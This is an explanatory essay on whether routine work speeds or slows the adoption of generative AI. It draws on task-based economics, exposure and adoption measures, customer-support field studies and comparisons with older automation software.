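# Does routine work speed up or hold back the adoption of generative AI?

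## What are routine work and AI adoption, and how are they measured?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or speech on request. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. About half of American employees now use AI at work at least occasionally, but use varies widely between jobs. Economists make opposite predictions about routine jobs, which consist largely of tasks done the same way each time. Some expect adoption to be fast in these jobs, because a short task that recurs all day is easy to automate and each repetition brings a saving. Others expect it to be slow, because earlier software already does much of the work that a machine could do in these jobs, and workers who must follow a fixed procedure have little room to try a new tool. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, a study of workers in 35 European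 countries, sets out both predictions and treats the choice between them as an empirical question.

"Routine" and "adoption" can each be defined in several ways. Routine work could be associated with slow adoption under one pair of definitions and fast adoption under another, so both terms need to be defined first.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The usual starting point is the task approach, which Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) developed in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* to explain why demand for educated workers rose as computers spread. Economists already called this pattern skill-biased technical change, but the three objected that the term labelled a correlation without explaining it. They instead treated a job as a bundle of tasks, such as moving an object, making a calculation or sorting out a discrepancy, and asked whether a computer could do each one.

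Autor and colleagues call a task routine if somebody can write instructions for it that cover every contingency. A computer can take over any such task because it carries out stored instructions, as the Jacquard loom of 1801 did when it wove patterns from a program punched onto cards. Nonroutine tasks, which are all the rest, need not be difficult. Most adults can drive through city traffic and read a scrawled handwritten cheque, but both tasks counted as nonroutine because nobody could state the rules people follow in doing them.

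Both office work and manual work can be routine or nonroutine. A bank teller handling standard requests does routine office work, and someone who fits the same part over and over on an assembly line does routine manual work. The nonroutine examples included medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing, which later writers group as abstract tasks (those that require problem-solving, learning or judgement). Cleaning and truck driving were the two examples of nonroutine manual work.

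In mathematical form the argument is short. Output Q depends on routine labour L_R, computer capital C and nonroutine labour L_N:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. The formula adds routine labour and computers together, so either can replace the other unit for unit, and no employer will pay a person more for routine work than a computer costs. When the price of computing falls by 1%, firms raise the ratio of routine to nonroutine input by about 1/β per cent, and computers supply all of the increase. Workers move into nonroutine tasks, where cheaper routine input has made their work more valuable. The response is stronger in more routine industries, where β is smaller.

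Autor and colleagues tested that last prediction on 140 American industries. They compared each industry's share of routine tasks in 1960, before computers had spread, with its rank in computer use in 1997. They estimated that an industry with a routine share 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 points higher in 1997, which corresponds to a roughly 13 percentage point higher share of workers using a computer. Routine work therefore seems to have sped up the previous wave of adoption, although the routine share explained only about a tenth of the variation between industries. The result also applies to industries, not individual workers. A bank might have bought many computers because it employed many tellers, even if other employees used them.

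Generative AI learns patterns from examples, so it does not need written rules. In 2003, software of this broad kind was mentioned in a footnote as still under development and as having played little part in the computer revolution. Chatbots can now draft legal writing, which was then a standard example of what computers could not do. Whether a task can be codified is no longer much of a guide to whether a machine can do it, though it is still a fair guide to where earlier computers were adopted.

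### Codifiable, repetitive, prescribed

People use "routine" for at least three properties of a job, and the properties often come apart.

One way work can be routine is by being codifiable, which means a programmer could write down its steps. A payroll clerk, for example, works out wages, tax and deductions by such steps, even if no two employees' cases are quite the same.

A task can be repetitive and still count as nonroutine under the 2003 definition, as reading handwritten cheques all day does.

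Work can also be tightly prescribed. A call-centre agent may hear a different problem on every call and need some judgement to understand it, but the employer fixes the order of the questions, the wording and the time per call. The agent lacks task discretion, which is a worker's control over the order, method and speed of their own tasks.

The two predictions rely on different meanings of "routine". People who expect fast adoption are thinking mainly of repetitive work, while people who expect slow adoption are thinking partly of codifiable work, which older software could already do, and partly of prescribed work, in which workers are not allowed to experiment. Researchers who measure only one of these properties can test only part of the argument.

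Existing measures seldom distinguish codifiable work from prescribed work. Autor and colleagues defined routine work as codifiable, but they had to measure it with ratings from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a US government handbook whose examiners had observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. For routine office work, they chose the rating for adaptability to set limits, tolerances or standards, which is closer to prescription. For routine manual work, they chose finger dexterity, which non-routine work such as surgery also requires. These choices were reasonable given what the handbook contained, and they were open about its limits, but later research still has this gap between concept and measure.

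Fixed occupation scores and workers' own reports can show opposite trends in routine work. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, from the EU agency that studies working conditions, measures repetitiveness and standardisation separately in 15 European countries between 1995 and 2015. Highly routine jobs shrank as a share of employment. That shift, which is all that a fixed score for each occupation would capture, should have lowered average repetitiveness by 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100, but the repetitiveness workers reported rose by 2.2 points. Either the work within jobs became more repetitive, or workers became more likely to describe it that way.

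### One index and one survey question

Many studies squeeze a job's task ratings into a single number, the routine task intensity index:

RTI = ln(routine) − ln(manual) − ln(abstract)

In the formula, ln is the natural logarithm. "Manual" means nonroutine manual work such as driving or cleaning, and routine manual work such as assembly counts as "routine". The table shows the formula applied to two invented jobs, with each kind of task rated from 1 to 10, and includes an invented answer to a survey question.

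| | Payroll clerk | Long-distance lorry driver |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 8 | 2 |
| Manual tasks | 2 | 8 |
| Abstract tasks | 2 | 2 |
| RTI | ln 8 − ln 2 − ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 2 − ln 8 − ln 2 = −2.08 |
| "How monotonous is your work?" (0 to 10) | 4 | 8 |

The clerk's job is much more routine than the driver's according to the index, but the driver's is more routine according to the survey question, because the driver spends the day on a motorway while the clerk deals with queries and odd cases. Both measures can be right, since the index measures how codifiable the work is and the question measures how tedious it is. Henseke measures routine work with survey questions about monotonous and repetitive tasks, so his results bear most directly on repetition.

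The index measures routine work relative to other tasks, so a job rated 4 for routine, 2 for manual and 1 for abstract tasks also scores 0.69, even though its routine rating is half the clerk's. Because the formula subtracts abstract tasks, a job with plenty of both routine and abstract work gets a middling score, and a low score may reflect a lot of abstract work rather than little routine work. An assembly worker rated 8, 2 and 2 would also get the same score as the payroll clerk, which is awkward for studying generative AI, since that technology mostly handles text.

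Specialists often make complaints of this sort. *Rethinking the measurement of occupational task content* finds serious shortcomings in both the theory and the execution of the usual measures. It uses European survey data from 2000 to 2015 to build two indices, one for routine task intensity and one for task complexity, so that a routine job is not automatically counted as simple.

### Exposure: what generative AI could do

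Exposure is how far generative AI could in principle speed up a job's tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. A widely used measure comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took 19,265 task descriptions, covering 1,016 occupations, from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. Human raters and, separately, the AI model GPT-4 used a rubric to judge whether a person could do each task equally well in much less time with access to a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, or to software built on one. Adding up the ratings for a job's tasks gives a score for the job.

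The exposure scores depend heavily on whether they count software built on a language model. With a language model alone, about 15% of all tasks in the US economy counted as exposed. With purpose-built software around the model, the share rose to between 47% and 56%. The human raters put only 3% of workers in jobs where a language model alone exposed more than half of the tasks. Counting every kind of supporting tool raised that figure to as much as 49%. The raters had the chatbots of early 2023 in mind, and models have improved a lot since, so these scores probably understate what generative AI could do in many jobs now.

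Eloundou and colleagues found that exposure to large language models correlates positively with writing and programming skills, and negatively with measures of manual routineness and exposure to robots. An analysis that groups bank tellers with assemblers may therefore find that routine workers rarely use generative AI simply because a chatbot can't do manual work. It makes more sense to compare jobs that the technology could help equally but that differ in how routine they are.

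Exposure measures AI's potential in a job, not its actual use. Eloundou and colleagues declined to predict adoption, and their rubric does not distinguish tools that help workers from tools that replace them. To connect potential with use, researchers estimate the exposure–adoption slope, which is how much the chance of using AI rises as a job's exposure rises. If 5% of workers in barely exposed jobs use AI and 30% in highly exposed jobs do, the slope is steep. If the second figure were 10%, the slope would be nearly flat and most of the potential would be unused. Routine work might lower use by the same amount at every level of exposure, or it might flatten the slope by lowering use most in the most exposed jobs. A simple comparison of user rates cannot distinguish these two effects.

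### Adoption: who uses it, and how often

Adoption is actual use at work, by a worker or a firm. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which tracks AI use in American workplaces, reports that in August 2026, 53% of employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week (Gallup's threshold for frequent use), and 16% daily. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) give the corresponding figures for the first two quarters of the year.

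| US employees, 2026 | Any use | Frequent use | Daily use | Say their organisation has integrated AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 50% | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Second quarter | 52% | 30% | 15% | 47% |
| Third quarter | 53% | 32% | 16% | 49% |

Frequent use has grown at least as fast as any use, so part of the growth must come from occasional users who now use AI more often. The choice of column could easily change a conclusion about routine jobs. In the first column, someone who tried a chatbot twice this year and someone who works with one all day both count as users. If a task recurs fifty times a day, only the all-day user seems to have handed it over to AI.

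For *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) gave respondents a short definition of generative AI with a few product names, then asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In January and February 2026, 43% of American workers said yes, as did 32% of workers across six European countries, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. In *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, Nordqvist (2026) reports a later figure from the American survey on which they modelled theirs: 45.2% in May, up from 40.7% the previous November. Gallup's figure for the same quarter was 52%, but Gallup asks about AI in general and counts people who use it a few times a year.

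The May survey also estimated that 6.3% of the nation's working hours involve generative AI, even though nearly half of workers use it. The share of workers and the share of hours are both fair measures of adoption.

Surveys of firms give very different figures. Bick and colleagues cite official surveys from 2025 in which only 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms used AI. But these surveys asked about AI "for the production of goods or services", which leaves out firms that use it only for marketing or accounts. The European survey also asked about other purposes, and the share of firms using AI for any business purpose was five times as large. Henseke gives the EU figure for firms with ten or more employees as 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The US Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, though Bick and colleagues think the new version still misses some use. The two kinds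 of report would be hard to compare even with a perfect question, because a company of a thousand people counts as an adopter if one department uses AI.

Workers and firms may also be describing different events. In worker-led adoption, an employee starts using a chatbot alone, perhaps without telling anyone, and managers may not know. In employer-led adoption, the firm introduces the tool, and workers may not know they are using AI. Bick and colleagues warn that their question catches only AI that respondents are aware of using. Surveys of workers are especially likely to miss employer-led adoption in routine jobs. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a review of research on the task approach, separates technologies that make people better at tasks they keep from technologies that take tasks away from them. If an insurer installs an AI system that sorts incoming claims, the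 clerk who used to sort them may truthfully answer that she does not use AI, and a survey of workers will record her routine job as one that generative AI has not reached, even though the insurer has adopted it.

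## Why might short, repetitive tasks speed adoption?

A clerk at an online shop, for example, might answer customer messages that are mostly about late parcels, refunds and forgotten passwords. Messages and replies are both text, so it is clear what an AI system would receive and what it would have to produce. The shop has years of old messages and replies on file, which a developer can use to train a system. The shop can also tell fairly well whether a reply worked, because a customer whose problem remains will write again. Since the same few problems come up all day, a system that saves a minute on one message will probably save another minute on the next.

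Generative AI may spread quickly in routine jobs because clear inputs and outputs, plentiful examples and measurable results make a task easier to hand over, and repetition makes handing it over more worthwhile. By contrast, an analyst who writes a long report each week on a new subject has few past examples to offer a developer, and colleagues may disagree about whether a given report is good.

Henseke traces the prediction to Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018). In *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, they scored American occupations by how well their tasks suit machine learning, which is software that learns from examples. The scores support parts of the argument, but the three researchers did not conclude that routine jobs are the most suitable.

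### The suitability rubric

The scoring rubric grew out of *What can machine learning do* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017), which listed eight features that make a task suitable for machine learning. The left-hand column of the table paraphrases them. The right-hand column gives a rough judgement of whether a task is more likely to have each feature if people do it over and over. That judgement is not from the article.

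| A task suits machine learning better if... | Does repetition help? |
|---|---|
| it turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs | Often, because repeated cases tend to share a format |
| large digital data sets of past cases exist | Yes, if somebody recorded the cases |
| it gives clear feedback on a definable goal | Often, because a firm can compare many results |
| it needs no long reasoning or broad common sense | Usually, if the task is also short |
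| nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | No |
| people can tolerate some errors | No |
| the pattern to learn changes slowly | Often |
| it needs no dexterity or mobility | No |

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list is partly out of date because they had in mind systems that learn one task from pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A chatbot is already trained on a huge body of general text, so a clerk can ask it to draft a reply even if the shop has kept no records. Past examples still matter when a developer builds a tool for one purpose. Current models can also work through long problems, so short tasks have lost some of their advantage.

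Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock extended the list to 23 statements. Raters on a crowdsourcing website judged 2,069 O*NET work activities against each statement, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers averaged the ratings to get a suitability score for each activity, and then for each of 964 occupations.

Two of the five highest-scoring occupations fit the argument. Credit authorisers and brokerage clerks, who process applications and transactions in a standard form, both scored 3.78. But concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.90, and undertakers and funeral directors scored 3.89, though few people would call a funeral director's work routine. Massage therapists had the lowest score, 2.78, followed by animal scientists and archaeologists.

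Most occupations scored too close together for their ranking to mean much. Half scored between 3.40 and 3.50, and economists, at 3.46, were very close to the average. Scores for individual tasks varied nearly three times as much as scores for occupations. Most occupations contained some suitable tasks, but few if any consisted entirely of them. A firm would therefore have to separate the suitable tasks from the rest of a job before it could automate them, and Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock expected this redesign of jobs to matter more than full automation.

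A task can suit machine learning without being repetitive. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell give the example of software that designed a heat exchanger, a device that moves heat from one fluid to another. Designing one is creative work, but an engineer can specify the weight, strength and cooling rate, and a simulator can test each candidate design. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell warn that the tasks suited to machine learning often differ from the routine tasks suited to earlier software, so "simply extrapolating past trends will be misleading". In the 2018 scores, suitability was slightly higher in lower-paid jobs, with a correlation of −0.14. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six projections of which jobs AI could affect. They found that in the projections published since 2020, exposure tends to be higher in better-paid and more complex jobs.

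Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) provide the best recent support for the argument in *What Jobs Can AI Learn*. They looked at reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and receives a score for each attempt. Much recent progress in AI has come from this method. They had an AI model rate 17,951 O*NET tasks on eight features, such as whether anyone can verify the result, how much one instance differs from the next, and whether a developer can simulate the setting cheaply. On the resulting 0–100 index, data entry keyers scored highest at 76, while payroll clerks scored 75 and order clerks 74. Office and administrative jobs averaged 53, second only to computing jobs at 56.

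People usually have office jobs like these in mind when they talk about routine work. But the ratings may partly reflect an assumption in the AI model's instructions. The model was instructed to take the occupation into account, on the grounds that a legal secretary's letters are routine and follow templates, while a chief executive's are strategic and high-stakes. Two other AI models produced very similar rankings, but their rankings may reflect the same assumption.

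Neither set of scores measures adoption. The 2018 rubric predates chatbots by several years, and its designers say it does not cover the economic, organisational, legal and cultural influences on whether anyone uses the technology. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that automation also depends on whether the wages saved would cover the cost of building a training environment for the task. How often the task is repeated could greatly affect whether they do.

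### How soon a small saving repays its cost

Suppose the clerk answers 100 messages a day and AI saves one minute on each. Setting up the tool, which includes connecting it to the shop's records, testing it and learning to use it, takes 40 hours of work. The time to repay that work is

working days to repay = set-up time ÷ (uses per day × time saved per use)

Suppose a clerk and an analyst each spend 40 hours setting up a generative AI tool. If the clerk saves one minute on each of 100 uses a day, the clerk recovers the set-up time in 24 working days (2,400 minutes ÷ 100 minutes a day). If the analyst saves two hours on each weekly report, the analyst saves 120 times as much per use but needs 20 weeks to recover the set-up time, because there is only one use a week.

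The clerk's advantage grows if colleagues can share the set-up. If 50 clerks answer the same kinds of message and use a single set-up, together they save 5,000 minutes a day and recover the 40 hours in about half a day. Fifty analysts writing about different subjects may have much less to share.

However, the advantage depends on set-up taking a lot of time. If both workers open a ready-made chatbot and spend two hours learning to use it, the clerk recovers the time in just over a day and the analyst in a week. Few people would reject a tool because they needed a week to recover two hours. So the argument is stronger for employer-led adoption, which usually takes more set-up, than for worker-led adoption.

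An hour of the analyst's time may also cost more than an hour of the clerk's. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock expected managers to concentrate on suitable tasks with a large wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their pay. Fifty clerks might qualify, and so might a small team of highly paid specialists, but a single clerk in a small shop probably wouldn't, however repetitive the work.

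### What happened in customer support

The best-known evidence that AI can help in this kind of job comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant, built on GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, that suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions.

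The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents on the same team started at different times because they first had to complete a three-hour training session, which only two people were available to teach, and the budget covered a limited number of places. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond compared how agents' performance changed after they got the tool with how it changed over the same months among agents without it. They observed 1,636 agents using the system.

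Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average, from a starting point of about two. Managers chose who trained when, so this was not a randomised trial, but a pilot in which the company chose the users at random gave similar results. The gains went mainly to weaker and newer agents:

| Agents | Change in problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| All | +15% |
| Least skilled fifth | +36% |
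| Most skilled fifth | No significant change |
| Less than one month in the job | About +0.7 problems an hour |
| More than a year in the job | No effect |

Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Quality fell slightly among the most skilled and most experienced agents. The assistant was trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of top performers, so it may have been passing on methods that the best agents already knew.

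This pattern gives employers another reason to adopt AI in routinised jobs. By industry estimates, about 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, and replacing one costs an American firm $10,000 to $20,000. A firm with so much turnover always has many novices, so a tool that mainly helps novices stays useful. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond estimated that the company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer working hours.

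They also tested whether AI helped more with common problems than with rare ones, a nearly direct test of the argument from repetition. Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access.

| How common the customer's problem was | Share of chats | Reduction in chat time | Minutes saved per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two commonest topics | 50% | About 10% | 4 to 5 |
| Moderately rare topics | 15% | 14% | 5 to 6 |
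| The rarest topics | 10% | 11% | 4 |

AI saved the most time per chat on moderately rare problems. Even a novice knows how to reset a password, so good advice about it adds little, while on the rarest topics the system had few past examples to learn from. Repetition gives the system more examples, but it also gives agents practice, which reduces the benefit of AI. Among equally common topics, AI cut chat time by 15% for the problems an agent had met least often and by 10% for those the agent had met most often.

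AI saves less time per chat on common problems, but more time in total because there are so many of them. In every 100 chats, AI saves 200 to 250 minutes on the 50 chats about the two most common topics, and 75 to 90 minutes on the 15 chats about moderately rare ones. An employer that pays for every hour would care about the totals, so frequent problems could still be the main reason to buy the tool.

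The study provides little evidence on whether routine jobs adopt AI sooner than others. The company chose the tool, paid for it and decided who could use it, so agents without access could not adopt it. Everyone in the data had the same occupation, so the study cannot compare them with analysts or managers. The researchers caution against generalising from one tool in one firm. They cite a 2021 survey in describing customer service as an industry at the forefront of AI adoption, but an industry can lead for reasons unrelated to repetition.

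Even with access to the tool, agents followed only 38% of its suggestions on average. They had some reason to use it, since bonuses for speed and successful resolutions made up 20% to 40% of their take-home pay, by managers' estimates. The share of suggestions they followed rose over the following months, and agents who had followed the fewest at first increased their use the most.

### Shorter chats, smaller gains

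The support chats lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what had gone wrong. The job changed little from week to week, but its tasks were not short. Ni, Wang and colleagues studied work much closer to the invented clerk's in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). Agents for Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, handled refunds, exchanges and delivery problems in chats that averaged under eight minutes. They followed standard procedures and could already search a library of prepared replies.

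For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen half of 5,940 fairly new agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Access cut the time to identify the customer's problem by 7.9%, but the length of the whole chat by only 1.1%, or about five seconds. Customer ratings rose slightly, and customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave agents no new solutions to offer and no extra authority, because the company's rules stayed the same.

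If AI saved the invented clerk five seconds per message instead of a minute, recovering the 40 hours spent on set-up would take 288 working days instead of 24. A company with thousands of agents could still find five seconds worthwhile, and Alibaba gave the assistant to all of its agents the day after the trial ended. But each agent gained very little. Agents with access used its suggestions in 29% of their chats on an average day, and 18% of them never used it. By a firm-level measure, Alibaba had adopted generative AI in this job, even though agents handled most chats without it.

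The two studies also differ in their tools, customers and countries, so the small effect doesn't prove that standardised work benefits less. The effect was small partly because agents often ignored the suggestions. But Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant in every chat, instead of none, would still shorten chats by only 4.1% among agents who used it because they had access. It seems that a short task with a fixed set of answers can be easy for AI to learn but leave little time for it to save.

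### Errors, checks and physical work

The calculation so far assumes that the AI's reply is right and that nobody has to read it. Machine learning is rarely completely accurate, which is why Brynjolfsson and Mitchell included tolerance for error among their criteria. A clumsy sentence in a reply about a late parcel does little harm, but a wrong figure in a payslip matters more, even though payroll work may be just as repetitive.

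Suppose the clerk in the example spends 20 seconds checking each draft, and each mistake that slips through takes 15 minutes to fix. The net saving per message is then the minute saved, minus the 20 seconds of checking, minus 15 minutes multiplied by the chance that a mistake slips through.

| Clerk with 100 messages a day | Net saving per day | Working days to repay 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No checks, no mistakes | 100 minutes | 24 |
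| 20-second checks, no mistakes | 67 minutes | 36 |
| 20-second checks, mistakes in 2% of replies | 37 minutes | About 65 |
| 20-second checks, mistakes in 5% of replies | Loss of 8 minutes | Never |

The tool no longer breaks even once mistakes affect more than about 4.4% of replies. The analyst has a larger margin, since ten minutes of checking per weekly report would delay the break-even point only from 20 weeks to about 22, although a serious mistake in the report could be expensive. Checks and mistakes recur as the tool is used, so they matter most when each use saves little.

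Easily checked results, which are supposed to favour repetitive work, help less here than it might seem. A shop can check its replies in bulk by counting how many customers write again, and a developer can use that information to improve the system. But the count arrives days too late to help the clerk, who has to judge whether each reply is right before sending it. An employer can skip this individual check only if it trusts the system enough to accept some mistakes. Neither customer-support company in these studies skipped it. Agents decided what to send, and the measured gains already account for the time they spent reading suggestions.

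Supervising automated systems can become routine work. Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler (2024), in *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation*, matched patents granted up to 2018 with the industries likely to use them, and with surveys of what German workers did in their jobs. Robots reduced routine tasks, while AI reduced abstract tasks, especially gathering information, and increased routine ones such as monitoring processes. The patents predate chatbots and show what technology was available to an industry, not what each firm installed. Still, if repetition sped up adoption, we would expect this earlier AI to have taken over routine tasks first, and it did not.

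Finally, much repetitive work is physical. Washing dishes involves short, repetitive tasks with clear results, but a chatbot cannot do it. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored any task that requires a body as zero, which ruled out 43.9% of the tasks they scored. Dishwashers, hotel cleaners and floor sanders scored zero overall, compared with 75 for payroll clerks. Robots might one day do such work, but a firm would have to buy and maintain a machine for each place where the work happens, whereas one piece of software can serve a whole office of clerks.

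## Why might earlier automation leave generative AI less to do?

Many online shops automated replies to their most common customer messages long before ChatGPT. A customer who picks "Where is my parcel?" from a menu gets a tracking link, and one who has forgotten a password gets a reset link. Generative AI would save clerks no time on these short, repetitive messages because clerks no longer answer them.

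People who expect earlier automation to slow adoption in routine jobs may be making any of three claims:

- Codifiable tasks, whose steps a programmer can write down, have already gone, so little remains for AI to take over.
- The tasks still need doing, but software does them cheaply and exactly, so AI has to beat the software and not a worker.
- The people who remain in these jobs do physical work, which a chatbot cannot do, or exceptions that older software could not handle.

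Each claim needs its own evidence. If earlier automation left the exceptions for people to handle, that could even speed up the adoption of generative AI, since a language model may be able to deal with cases that a fixed rule could not.

### How many routine tasks have gone?

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared the tasks that US government handbooks listed for each occupation in 1977 and in 2018. The handbooks word the same task differently, so the researchers used a language model to match descriptions by meaning. They counted 1977 tasks with no close match in 2018 as removed, and 2018 tasks with no close match in 1977 as added. They then had an AI model sort the tasks into routine, abstract and manual, and agreed with it on 89% of the 100 tasks they checked.

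| Share of tasks that were routine | Counting every task equally | Weighting tasks by employment |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks in 1977 | 50.4% | 41.9% |
| All tasks in 2018 | 32.2% | 36.3% |
| Tasks removed between 1977 and 2018 | 66.1% | 46.3% |
| Tasks added between 1977 and 2018 | 16.8% | 20.6% |

Many routine tasks disappeared from the handbooks, but their share weighted by employment fell by less than six percentage points in four decades. Many of the lost tasks probably belonged to occupations that employed few people. By this measure, more than a third of tasks were still routine in 2018, so the claim that routine tasks have already gone is at best partly true.

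Some of the removed tasks had also only changed form. In 1977, a file clerk might operate a keypunch, a machine that recorded data as holes in cards. By 2018, the list no longer included the keypunch but had a new task of entering data into computer systems, so a person was still typing in data.

Automation has also gone further in some workplaces than in others. In *Thriving in Times of Technological Change*, a doctoral thesis on the Dutch labour market, Cnossen (2022) notes that some office clerks still use paper files while other clerks use advanced databases. Technology "has not fully eradicated routine work", she writes, because some tasks are poorly suited to machines and some firms don't invest. The average amount of routine work in an occupation may therefore be a poor guide to how much remains in a particular office.

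### What low pay says about automation pressure

As part of his case for slow adoption, Henseke suggests that earlier digital technologies may already have put highly routinised jobs under pressure. He cites Cnossen's *Tasks, wages and new technologies* (2025). She matched workers' survey answers with administrative records, covering more than 180,000 people in the Netherlands from 2014 to 2020, and compared people who did different tasks within the same occupation. Workers who did abstract tasks or dealt with people tended to earn more, while those who did routine tasks tended to earn less. These pay differences varied with exposure to computers, robots and artificial intelligence.

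We would expect lower pay if computers compete with workers for routine tasks. But Cnossen measured wages, not how many tasks software had removed or how many workers used AI. Such a survey also includes only the routine tasks that people still do. And the data end about two years before ChatGPT's release, so we cannot tell from them whether workers in these jobs took up generative AI.

The thesis contains an earlier, related study of 155,781 Dutch workers, using surveys and pay records from 2008 to 2019. Routine work lowered pay more in industries that used computers heavily, which Cnossen interprets as a sign that computers were displacing routine work. However, her measure of routine work combined repetitive movements with a lack of control over the speed and order of tasks. Workers with little control may earn less because they have little bargaining power, regardless of what computers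 can do, and she raises a similar possibility.

Low wages could also slow adoption, because an employer saves less by automating an hour of low-paid work. This is separate from the argument about earlier automation, since it would apply even in an office that had never automated anything.

### When AI has to beat software

If software already does a task, the wage of the person who used to do it no longer affects the decision to adopt generative AI. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish automation, in which a machine takes over a worker's task, from improvements in machines that already do a task. Their example of an improvement is more powerful software that replaces an older way of managing inventory.

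Suppose a shop pays 50 cents for a clerk's reply, a tenth of a cent for an automatic template and one cent for a reply from a generative AI system. Replacing the clerk with AI saves 49 cents per reply, but replacing the template raises the cost by nine-tenths of a cent. Even if the AI were free, it could save only a tenth of a cent on each message that a template already answers.

Software that follows rules gives the same answer every time. A payroll program applies the same tax table to every payslip, and an employer that replaced it with a language model would have to check for mistakes the old program never made. The employer would do better to have a language model write or update the payroll program, which could then run without the model. The employer would have adopted generative AI, but the user would be a programmer rather than a payroll clerk.

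Older software can be expensive to maintain, though. Many offices use robotic process automation, software that follows fixed rules to carry out routine steps on a screen, such as copying figures from a web page into a form. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), a comparison of such software with AI agents in healthcare, cites research in which the software cut costs, time and errors on routine tasks. But somebody has to reconfigure the software when a web page changes its layout. AI agents, which can work out the steps themselves, adapt better to such changes, but may need more computing power and cost more to run on large numbers of tasks. So AI is most likely to replace older software where the screens change often and the volume of work is modest. Older software is hardest to replace on stable tasks that recur thousands of times a day, even though these should be ideal for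 AI according to the argument from repetition.

Firms can sometimes use both earlier automation and generative AI. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes how many established automation platforms now let users add a step that calls a language model. This step can draft a reply to a customer's email, summarise an incoming message or send it to the right member of staff, while the older software does the rest. In these firms, earlier automation could make generative AI easier to introduce, because the existing system already receives the messages and looks up the records.

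### Text that older software could not interpret

The best reply to the argument from earlier automation is that much routine office work involves free text. A rule can handle an order number on a form, but it has more trouble with a message from a customer who writes that the parcel "apparently arrived", that the neighbours haven't seen it and that she is leaving on Friday. A program that searches for keywords might find "arrived" and close the case. A clerk who reads such messages all day does repetitive work, but nobody could write rules to cover everything a customer might say.

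Henseke notes that language models extend automation to understanding language, writing text and code, and combining information, which earlier waves of automation left largely untouched. *LMRPA* (2024), a paper on adding language models to robotic process automation, describes the older tools as highly effective on structured, repetitive tasks but often poor with handwriting and complicated document layouts. On this view, earlier automation removed structured routine work and left generative AI other routine work, such as reading complicated documents.

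How much earlier automation leaves for generative AI to do depends on how much free text a routine job involves. A clerk who copies typed figures between two programs handles almost no free text, and older software could probably do the job if the employer chose to buy it. A clerk who reads doctors' letters and records the relevant details for an insurer works almost entirely with free text.

Firms have also found ways to avoid free text. The menu on the shop's website makes customers sort their own messages into categories that a rule can handle, so the shop no longer needs software to interpret them. Older systems could also handle documents to a limited extent. Popular automation tools already include programs that turn a scanned page into characters, as *LMRPA* points out, although this is much easier than working out what the writer of a letter wants.

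### What remains when the simpler tasks go

Autor and Thompson theorize about what happens to the rest of a job after automation. They assume that an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and that each worker must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over. Some tasks need expertise, which they define as the ability to do a specific task, and others are simple enough for almost anyone.

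If software removes the simpler tasks, workers spend more time on the difficult ones. Their pay rises, but fewer people are qualified for the job, so employment falls relative to other occupations. If software removes the difficult tasks instead, more people can do what remains, so employment rises and pay falls. The same technology can therefore have opposite effects on two jobs that both involved a lot of routine work.

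The main example compares two kinds of clerk. Pay is per hour and adjusted for inflation.

| | Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of tasks open to automation | Recording transactions, reconciling bank statements | Checking stock against specifications, computing prices |
| Examples of tasks that remained | Solving problems, making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
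| US employment, 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| US employment, 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Average pay, 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Average pay, 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson tested the theory on 303 American occupations. They scored the expertise each task requires by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. For example, an electrician's task of threading wire through "conduits" scores higher than a task described in everyday words. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's expertise predicted an 18% rise in pay. Employment tended to move in the opposite direction, as the theory predicts.

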